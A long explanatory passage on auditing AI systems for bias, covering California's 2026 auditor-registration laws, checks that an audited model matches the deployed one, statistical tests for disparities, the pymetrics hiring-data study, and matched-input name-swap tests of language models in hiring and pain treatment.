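Behzad and colleagues had public research grants and no obligations to LinkedIn. An auditor who needs the company's records seldom has that freedom, so the contract has to protect her. It should set her fee in advance, regardless of her findings, and let her disclose any part of the system that the company excluded from the audit. The company may reasonably check a draft for factual errors and trade secrets by a set date, but it shouldn't be able to block publication. The agreement under which researchers audited the hiring-software firm pymetrics barred the firm from blocking publication.

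Someone also has to judge whether the auditor is competent and honest. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), Quiñonero Candela, Wu and colleagues at LinkedIn promised to explore audits by "vetted external expert groups", which leaves open who would vet them. If the company does, it is unlikely to approve its critics. US financial auditors answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers them and sets common standards. California has begun to build a similar system for AI.

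Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The law defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so it appears not to cover unsolicited academic studies like the LinkedIn audit.

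Registered auditors may accept a reasonable fee, but they can't audit their own work, and they can't have any other interest that would impair their independence. Nobody who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may take part. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are working on the audit.

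The auditor must give the company a report that covers the results, possible remedies and any important gaps in her access. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The public will be able to look up an auditor's methods, with trade secrets removed, and report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for misconduct. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting the law's standards on reports and independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

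The second law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, creates a higher tier of auditors. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market rates but can't let payment depend on the result. They must report annually on their methods and relevant changes in their funding, though not on what their audits found. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits. The final law leaves the agency to consult working groups and draw on existing standards.

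Neither law requires a company to have its AI audited, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law's framework voluntary. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring yearly independent audits of major developers of the most advanced AI. California instead gives companies an incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, although it doesn't decide the case.

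OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting its own rules before national and international standards were ready. A company can also hire a registered auditor, receive a damning report and keep it secret, which is probably the larger weakness for bias audits.

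### Checking that the audited system is the deployed one

A company can give an auditor a different version of its AI system from the one it deploys. This may happen by accident, if engineers prepare a copy for the audit and then keep improving the original. A company may also do it on purpose, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

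The auditor should first record the version of the model she is testing, its instructions and filters, the cutoff score and the date. She can also ask for a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that the public service is running that file, so she also has to check that the service behaves like the model she tested.

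If the deployer keeps logs, the auditor can pick past decisions at random, run the same inputs through her copy of the system and check whether the results match. The sample has to be fairly large. If the two versions give different results for one input in 100, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing the difference, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. She should sample each protected group separately, because a sample of everybody could easily miss a change that affects only one small group.

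An auditor without logs can check whether her copy of the system matches the public service by sending both the same unpublished queries. For the public service, she can use ordinary accounts that the company can't connect with her. Chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, so she first needs to measure how often the public service's own answers vary. Only differences beyond that level suggest that her copy is a different version.

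Behzad and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing the live product without warning, although the full version of Recruiter may rank people differently from Recruiter Lite. Even if the audited version matches the deployed one exactly, that finding holds only for the day of the check, since developers sometimes change models without announcing it. An auditor with a contract can require the developer to give notice of changes and allow the comparison to be repeated.

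## Measuring disparities in records of real decisions

An auditor with a deployer's decision logs can measure how a system treated real people. For each decision, she needs the person's group, the outcome, and the job, loan or service at stake. The person's group is often missing, and an auditor who ignores which job, loan or service was at stake can overlook most of the bias in the records.

The auditor also has to decide whom to count. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) gives the example of checking whether New York hires too few women as firefighters in Brooklyn. The baseline could be the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and the two might give different answers. For screening software, the natural baseline is everyone the software scored, though this leaves out people whom an earlier filter removed. Each person should count once per position, because standard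 tests treat every row as separate evidence and would count an applicant who resubmits a form 20 times as 20 people.

### Testing whether chance could explain a gap

The screener in the earlier example advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. A system that treated both sexes alike would still produce unequal numbers most of the time, just as two runs of 100 coin tosses rarely give the same number of heads. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the typical size of a gap due to chance:

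$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example, $\hat{p}$ is 90 ÷ 200, or 0.45, and the denominator is 0.070. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by 0.070 gives a z of about 1.4.

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because an unbiased system would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. Such a system would produce a z of at least 1.4 in either direction about 16% of the time (a p-value of 0.16), so this gap is not significant.

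The screener may still treat men and women unequally. The 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. Women's true rate could be under two-thirds of men's or slightly higher than men's. Publishing the interval is more honest than reporting "no significant difference".

The z-test relies on an approximation that works poorly for small groups. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by calculating the probability of every possible split of the successful applicants between the groups. If 10 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women advance, the z-test gives a p-value of 0.047 and Fisher's test gives 0.096, so only the z-test finds a significant difference at the usual 0.05 level. An auditor should therefore name the test before seeing the data, so that nobody can choose a test for its result.

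### How many people an audit needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real gap of a given size. If the screener's true selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, an audit of 100 people from each group has only about 29% power, so it would miss the gap roughly seven times in ten. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which requires approximately this many people in each group:

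$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)}{(s_1-s_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% target. For rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the formula gives 385 people per group and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so the audit needs about 390 per group. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people.

For measures without a simple power formula, an auditor can estimate power by simulation. *Recommendation or Discrimination?* (2019), a study of bias in recommendation systems, did this by generating artificial datasets with a known amount of bias, testing each one, and counting how often the test detected the bias. An auditor should estimate power before collecting data and publish the estimate with her results. If her audit had 29% power, finding no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness.

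Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a system selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49.5% of 100,000 women, the gap is statistically significant (z = 2.2), yet the impact ratio is 0.99. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* argues that the rule is not a proper test statistic and prefers significance tests. Those tests are better for judging whether a gap could be due to chance, but they don't show whether it is large enough to matter.

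Auditors who follow the traditional US guidance report adverse impact only when the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is significant. Requiring both filters out chance results and trivial gaps, but a large employer with a ratio of 0.85 also passes, however many people lose out. Reporting the shortfall as well helps, meaning how many more members of the group would have advanced at the other group's rate. In the original example, the shortfall is ten women.

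### Many comparisons and small groups

An auditor who runs a z-test on each of 1,000 job positions should expect about 50 significant results even if none of the positions is biased. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the positions she flags, usually to 5%. She ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one an allowance. With five positions, the allowance starts at 0.05 ÷ 5, or 0.01, and rises by 0.01 at each rank. She then finds the last p-value that falls within its allowance, and flags that position and every position above it:

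| Position | p-value | Allowance | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Clerk | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Analyst | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Engineer | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| Manager | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The engineering job would have counted as significant if she had tested it alone. The correction reduces false alarms but misses some real disparities, so it suits a public claim about how many positions are biased. The uncorrected list may be more useful for deciding where to investigate further. Either way, she should report how many tests she ran, because readers can't interpret three significant results without knowing whether they came from five tests or 500.

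Groups defined by two characteristics, such as Black women, often contain few people. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 applicants are Black women, and it advances 40% of them and 50% of everyone else. The test would detect this gap only a little over a quarter of the time. More records on other applicants would barely help, because even with an unlimited comparison group, the audit would need about 195 Black women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Leaving small groups out would hide the people about whom least is known. An auditor can instead combine several years of data, if the system hasn't changed in that time, or publish the figure with its confidence interval as a lead to follow up.

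### How pooling hides a disparity, or creates one

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 from each apply for jobs in finance:

| | Group A advances | Group B advances | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 (against B) |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (against A) |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

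An auditor who pooled the records would find no disparity, because the two groups' totals match exactly. But within each job the ratio is below 0.8 and z is about 3. The system favours group A for warehouse work and group B for finance.

Pooling jobs can also produce a disparity that exists in none of them. Suppose the screening software advances 80% of warehouse applicants and 40% of finance applicants in both groups. If 150 members of group A apply to finance and 50 to the warehouse, while group B does the reverse, then 100 of 200 people from A advance and 140 of 200 from B. The pooled ratio is 0.71, though both groups advance at the same rate within each job. The difference comes from which jobs people applied for, not from the software. The application pattern may still be worth investigating, perhaps by looking at the job advertisements.

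Separating the jobs leaves fewer people in each comparison. If an employer fills 40 positions, each with ten male and ten female applicants, and advances five men and four women every time, the difference in any single position is not close to statistically significant. The Mantel–Haenszel test combines the results for each position without pooling the applicants. It calculates how many women would have advanced in each position at that position's overall rate, here 4.5, and adds up the shortfalls. A shortfall of 0.5 per position adds up to 20 over the 40 positions, and z is about 2.8. This method works when the disparities run in the same direction. In the warehouse and finance example they would cancel out, so an auditor should also look at the separate results.

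### The pymetrics records

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent study of hiring software, shows how much pooling can conceal. It analysed about 4.2 million applications screened by the software company pymetrics. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

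Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as attitude to risk, processing speed and altruism. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications. Employers received about 2,400 applications per position, so they were unlikely to look at the rejected ones again. The games did not reveal applicants' names or schools, and pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from every model.

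The researchers received the data under an agreement with pymetrics whose terms were fairly good for an audit that depended on voluntary access. During a 30-day review, the company could remove confidential information from a draft but could not otherwise change the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the publication record its efforts. It could also end the agreement with 30 days' notice, which would have stopped the analysis but not removed the right to publish results. The researchers had to delete the data when their access ended and could not share it, so other people can't easily check their work.

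In the pooled data, no group had an impact ratio below 0.8, and the company's own researchers had earlier reported the same. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They limited this to positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled ratio | Positions with adverse impact | After correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
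|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 136 of 772 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 75 of 883 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 46 of 748 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 17 of 877 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The affected positions made up only 10.6% of the positions examined for Black applicants, but they received about 40,000 applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded. Dividing this shortfall by the 40,000 applications gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points, five times the pooled gap of 5.8 points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

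The method probably exaggerates the disparities a little, because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and a group may do best partly by luck. But luck would affect white applicants too, and the same procedure showed adverse impact against them in only 0.5% of positions after correction, so luck can't plausibly explain the result for Black applicants.

The effect of the comparison group is clearer when the researchers split each race by sex. The share of applications that went to positions with adverse impact against the applicant's own group rose to 43.8% for Black women and 35.4% for Black men, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Much of this increase may come from measuring each group against the best of a larger number of groups, rather than from a compounded disadvantage. White applicants' average ratio across positions also fell, from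 0.96 to 0.91 for women and 0.92 for men, even though their selection rates hardly changed. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the racial disparities were similar for both sexes. Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

The study can't establish that anyone broke the law, because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Some employers also divided the scores into three or five bands instead of using the 0.5 cutoff, so their actual disparities may have differed from those the study measured. But the study does show that an employer can't rely on a supplier's pooled figures as a defence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately and point out that New York City's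 official guidance for bias audits appears to merge the data.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Because pymetrics screened applicants for many employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also check whether the same people were rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, about 10% (over 3,500 people) received no recommendations. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them (about 20 people) received no recommendations.

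Part of the explanation is that the company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them in later applications. Employers also sometimes shared a model, so an applicant who failed it at one company would automatically fail it at the other.

The researchers compared this pattern with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive to relying on one supplier. However, the experimenters designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Independent employers who agreed about which real applicants were weak would also reject the same people repeatedly,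 so the comparison can't separate the effect of a shared supplier from that of real differences between applicants.

In a simulation, the researchers ran 495 pymetrics models on 939 of the applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, so none was unsuitable for every position. But when the simulated applicants chose among positions related to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

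In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that this kind of exclusion is as harmful as it seems. The number of vacancies doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use, so the same number of people end up without a job either way. If all firms rank candidates identically, the runner-up at the first firm can still be hired by the second, because the first choice is no longer available. Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing a screening stage has little value to someone who doesn't get the job.

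Hedden and Raghavan's argument is convincing about the total number of people without work, but it doesn't settle who those people are. They accept that a shared algorithm may leave different people jobless, and that one with an extreme bias against a group would reliably shut that group out. An auditor should therefore check whether the people rejected everywhere come disproportionately from one group. This is easier when a single supplier holds all the records, which Hedden and Raghavan count as a point in favour of shared algorithms.

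### When group data are missing

About 60% of the people in the pymetrics records had no recorded race, and 52% had no recorded sex, because some employers did not let the company ask and some applicants chose not to answer. Bommasani and colleagues think they underestimated the total adverse impact as a result, because they couldn't count every affected applicant and had to drop positions with too few answers. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the missing answers could bias an impact ratio in either direction. For example, the company asked for these details at the end of the games. If Black applicants who felt they had played badly were especially likely to skip the questions, the recorded ratio would look better than the true one.

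Self-reporting is still the best source of group data, because people know their own identity better than anyone who guesses it. Its accuracy depends on the options the form offers. For example, the pymetrics form used US racial categories for applicants worldwide, although the most common city in the data was London.

The law sometimes prevents a deployer from collecting demographic data. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race or sex, except for mortgages, where the law requires lenders to collect the information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act adds a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but it is meant for the companies responsible for a system and may not cover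 outside auditors.

The workforce reports that the EEOC dropped in December 2026 covered a company's existing workers, not its applicants, so auditors could never use them to calculate selection rates. Their loss matters more to regulators deciding whom to investigate than to auditors. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said it would make discrimination harder to prove, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

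Employers still have reasons to keep such data. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may require it and that either side in a discrimination case could use it. California requires larger private employers to report pay by race and sex and, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, has required them since January 2026 to store the demographic data for these reports separately from personnel records. It makes sense to store applicants' demographic data separately too, so that an auditor can link race to outcomes but the people who make the decisions can't see it.

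### Inferring race from names and addresses

Where nobody has asked, an auditor can estimate a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood. Census data give the racial make-up of people with a particular surname and the share of each racial group that lives in a particular area. The usual method multiplies the two:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

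Suppose that 20% of people with a certain surname are Black and 80% are white, and that an area is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black people and 1 in every 100,000 white people. Multiplying each group's surname percentage by its area figure gives 0.6 for Black and 0.8 for white, so someone with that surname in that area has a 43% chance of being Black (0.6 ÷ 1.4). An auditor can assign each person to the most likely group, or count this person as 0.43 of a Black applicant and 0.57 of a white one. The second approach keeps the uncertainty in the data but doesn't remove the errors.

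Random mistakes make a real gap look smaller, as they would have with the race labels in the LinkedIn audit, but mistakes that depend on where people live can exaggerate it. If 60 of a lender's 100 Black applicants live in mostly Black areas and 40 in mostly white ones, and the lender approves 40% of the first group, 60% of the second and 60% of white applicants, its true approval rate for Black applicants is 48% and the impact ratio is 0.8. If the method wrongly labels the 40 people in mostly white areas as white, the measured rate for Black applicants falls to 40% and the ratio to 0.67, because the Black applicants who were approved more often are no longer counted as Black.

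An auditor can infer sex fairly well from first names, but can't infer disability from a name or address. An auditor who has to infer race should ask a sample of people their race, compare their answers with the estimates, and report the error rate for each group. Estimates that are reliable enough for totals may still be wrong about many individuals, so the deployer should not add them to anyone's file.

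### Calculating the range of possible ratios

An auditor can also leave the missing data blank and calculate how much they could change the result. Take a group with $n$ known members, of whom the system selected $s$, and suppose there are $x$ people whose group nobody recorded. The group's selection rate is lowest if all $x$ people belong to it and the system rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the system selected them all:

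$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\leq\; \text{selection rate} \;\leq\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) used these bounds in a review of New York City's published bias audits. Dividing the bounds by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a system selected 90 of a group's 200 known members, a rate of 0.45, and the most-selected group's rate is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.9, which is above four-fifths. If another 100 people are unclassified, the group's rate could be anywhere from 90 ÷ 300, or 0.30, to 190 ÷ 300, or 0.63. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27, so the auditor can't tell from these records which group is worse off.

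An auditor with full decision logs can narrow the range, because she knows what happened to the unclassified people even if she doesn't know their group. Suppose the system selected 50 of them and rejected 50. In the worst case, the group includes all 50 who were rejected and none of the others, so its rate is 90 ÷ 250, or 0.36. In the best case, it includes only the 50 who were selected, and its rate is 140 ÷ 250, or 0.56. The ratio must then be between 0.72 and 1.12.

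Both calculations assume that the other group's rate stays at 0.5, as Gerchick and colleagues did, but the unclassified people could also belong to that group. If that group also has 200 known members, and the 50 successful unclassified people belong to it while the 50 rejected ones belong to the first group, its rate rises to 0.6 and the ratio falls to 0.6. Reversing the assignment gives a ratio of 1.4. An auditor who wants to claim that the missing data can't change her conclusion should use this wider range.

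These extremes are unlikely, since unclassified people rarely all belong to one group. Assuming that they have the same racial mix as everyone else gives a narrower range, but Gerchick and colleagues found little support for that assumption in research on how employers collect such data. With enough missing data, the bounds become too wide to be useful. If a position has 1,000 applicants, 600 of them unclassified, and the system recommended 21 of the 40 known Black applicants, the true recommendation rate for Black applicants could be anything from 3% to 97%.

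In that case the auditor needs more answers, because more calculation won't help. She could contact a random sample of the unclassified people, explain the purpose of the audit and ask them for the missing information. This should work well where the employer never asked. It will work less well with people who have already declined, and she should still count anyone who declines again as unknown when calculating the bounds.

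## Testing a system with matched inputs

An auditor who has no records, or whose records don't include people's race, can test the system with invented people. In a matched-input test, she gives the system two inputs that differ only in the person's apparent group and compares the answers. She assigned each person's group and made their qualifications equal, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the detail she changed.

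The test only catches systems that respond to signs of a person's group. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race, and the pymetrics games didn't reveal applicants' names, so swapping names would have found nothing wrong with either.

### Running the test

Suppose a language model reads job applications and recommends whether a recruiter should phone each candidate. The auditor first writes realistic applications, or adapts real ones. Most should be borderline, because a different name can't improve the chances of a candidate whom the model always accepts.

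The cases also shouldn't contain the answer the system is asked to give. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews (2026) first wrote cases that included the patient's own pain rating. When they asked four models to assess the pain, two copied the patient's number every time and the others did so in most answers. Copied ratings can't show whether a model is biased, so the researchers removed the patients' ratings from the cases.

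Next, the auditor copies each case and changes only the group cue, such as the name. This is easy to get wrong. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes a side test in which the schedule for assigning names gave Black applicants weaker applications on average. Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the gap shrank to 0.01 when names were compared on the same applications.

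Each group needs several names. In the pain audit, the model Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The two white men's names were Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker. An auditor who had used only that name might have reported a bias against white men.

The auditor then sends each version several times, in separate conversations and in random order, and pairs the answers. Pairs with the same answer say nothing about which group does better. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the first group's candidate advances, $c$ the number in which only the second group's does, and $n$ the number of all pairs, then:

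$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The second formula is McNemar's test. It treats the pairs with different answers as coin tosses, which should split about evenly if the name doesn't matter. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 953 pairs, only the white-named candidate advanced, and in 443, only the Black-named candidate did. The gap in advancement rates is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 2.4. The test's z-score is almost 14, so chance can't plausibly explain the result.

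McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job advertisement for four pairs. They therefore also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements. Running the same few cases many times does not replace writing more cases. If an auditor has only six cases, even a result where all six lean the same way has a 2 in 64 (about 3%) probability of happening by chance, however often the auditor runs each one.

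### History: from employers to language models

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent 83,000 applications, the same ones that Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics records, and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

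These experiments were slow, and no researcher could send one employer the same résumé under 40 names without arousing suspicion. A language model normally has no memory of the previous request, so an auditor can send it thousands of versions in a day.

The first audits of language models soon produced conflicting results. Q-Pain, a set of medical cases published in 2021, revealed differences by race and gender in GPT-2's and GPT-3's decisions about treating pain. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, and got worse advice when the names were associated with women and racial minorities. But Alex Tamkin and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 2 favoured minorities when they tested it on 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

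*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) adapted those 70 decisions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans, usually more strongly when the text stated the person's group than when it only gave a name. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are useful mainly for showing how the method developed.

### The noise floor

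The noise floor is how often a system changes its answer when the auditor runs the same input again. Language models have one because their output is usually partly random.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems that make a series of decisions about a patient give different answers to identical input, a rate called the floor. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times. The main model they tested gave different answers in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. The average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, so an auditor can't use a figure from another system.

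Suppose a résumé screener changes its answer in 12% of pairs when the name changes, and in 9% of pairs when the same résumé is run again unchanged. Only the three-percentage-point difference is evidence that the name matters. Most of the changes would have happened anyway, so reporting the full 12% as bias would be wrong. But the difference doesn't show how much the name matters or which group is disadvantaged.

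To see why, let $p$ be the probability that the screener advances a résumé under one name, and $q$ the probability under the other. Two runs under the first name differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two under the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. Runs under different names differ with probability:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{average noise floor}} + (p-q)^2$$

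The effect of the name is $p-q$, but it raises the rate of changed answers by only $(p-q)^2$. If the name shifts the probability by ten percentage points, that rate rises by one point.

A three-point excess can therefore accompany a large disparity. Suppose a screener gives 520 of 1,000 résumés the same answer every time under either name. It advances the other 480 a quarter of the time under a white name and never under a Black name. The answer then changes in 12% of pairs and the average floor is 9%, as in the example, but white applicants have an advantage of 12 percentage points. If the screener instead favoured the Black name in the same way for half of the 480, the 12% and the 9% would stay the same and the overall gap would be zero.

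An auditor should therefore report the direction of the changes as well as their number, and measure the floor for each name. She should also analyze each kind of job separately, as with decision records.

Auditors can reduce the noise by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped varying their answers, but a model on a commercial service still changed 2.3% of its answers. But the audit should use the deployer's setting, because at zero, a model that is only slightly more likely to say yes than no will say yes nearly every time. A small effect from a name can then reverse the decision.

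### An audit of pain treatment

Studies have repeatedly found that human clinicians give minority patients less treatment for pain than they give white patients. Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. Their audit is among the most thorough of its kind, partly because they measured the noise floor.

The researchers began with six cases of acute pain and four models whose weights are public. In different versions of each case, the patient was a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name. The researchers then expanded the audit to 17 models in 24 configurations. A model tested with step-by-step reasoning both on and off counted as two configurations. Seventeen of the configurations also answered 50 Q-Pain cases written by a clinician. In each answer, the model rated the patient's pain from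 0 to 10 and recommended treatment.

The expanded audit compared each group with white men in 1,386 ways, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Changing the patient's identity typically changed an answer only about half a percentage point more often than running the same prompt again.

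Six differences did remain statistically significant after a narrower correction within a single configuration, and all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men ten percentage points more often than to white men. All six appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that developers may have trained models to be careful around such labels, but they didn't test this.

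The evidence on opioids is weaker. The six-case study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. With the 50 Q-Pain cases, most differences in how often models offered an opioid were demonstrably under ten points, but the least certain could have been as large as 16. In one study of human emergency care, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, a gap that the audit's least precise comparisons could miss.

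In this audit, answers differed far more between models than by patients' race or sex. For white men in the Q-Pain cases, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Two copies of Gemma 3 differed by about 25 percentage points when they ran on different services at different numerical precision. A hospital could therefore change patients' treatment substantially by switching models, and finding no bias in one configuration doesn't show that another is unbiased.

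The researchers didn't register their hypotheses in advance and finalized them only after seeing the first study's results. They also required short answers in a fixed format, which may suppress biases that would show up in longer notes.

### Choosing how to signal the group

Most matched-input tests use names, but a system may also learn about a person's group from dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared these cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts. They asked three models for health, salary and legal advice that shouldn't depend on the user's race or gender.

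This gave nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of them, at least two cues pointed to racial bias in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of racial bias 32% of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, though, and the researchers used three lists of names, which tended to agree with one another.

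Names are a weak signal. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users from their names between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race. If a test with names finds no bias, the model may not have connected the names with a group.

Names can suggest more than race. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't treat its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because such names may also suggest that someone is an immigrant. The effects of dialect are even harder to interpret, because dialect changes the wording of the whole request. One of the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested never identified a user writing in African American English as Black, yet dialect still changed its advice. That change could still affect many Black users, but a developer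 couldn't fix it by removing references to race.

The best cues are probably those that will appear in the deployed system's inputs. These include names, schools and memberships for a résumé screener, and dialect and earlier conversations for a chatbot. The auditor should test several cues and report the result for each separately.

### Rating, ranking and the order of the list

The results could also depend on how the question is asked. In an earlier test on charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main analysis in advance and tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

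The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. When models rated job applicants from 1 to 5, Black names had an average advantage of 0.05 points, about half of what Lukk had reported. When models ranked four applicants, the researchers found no difference by race. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

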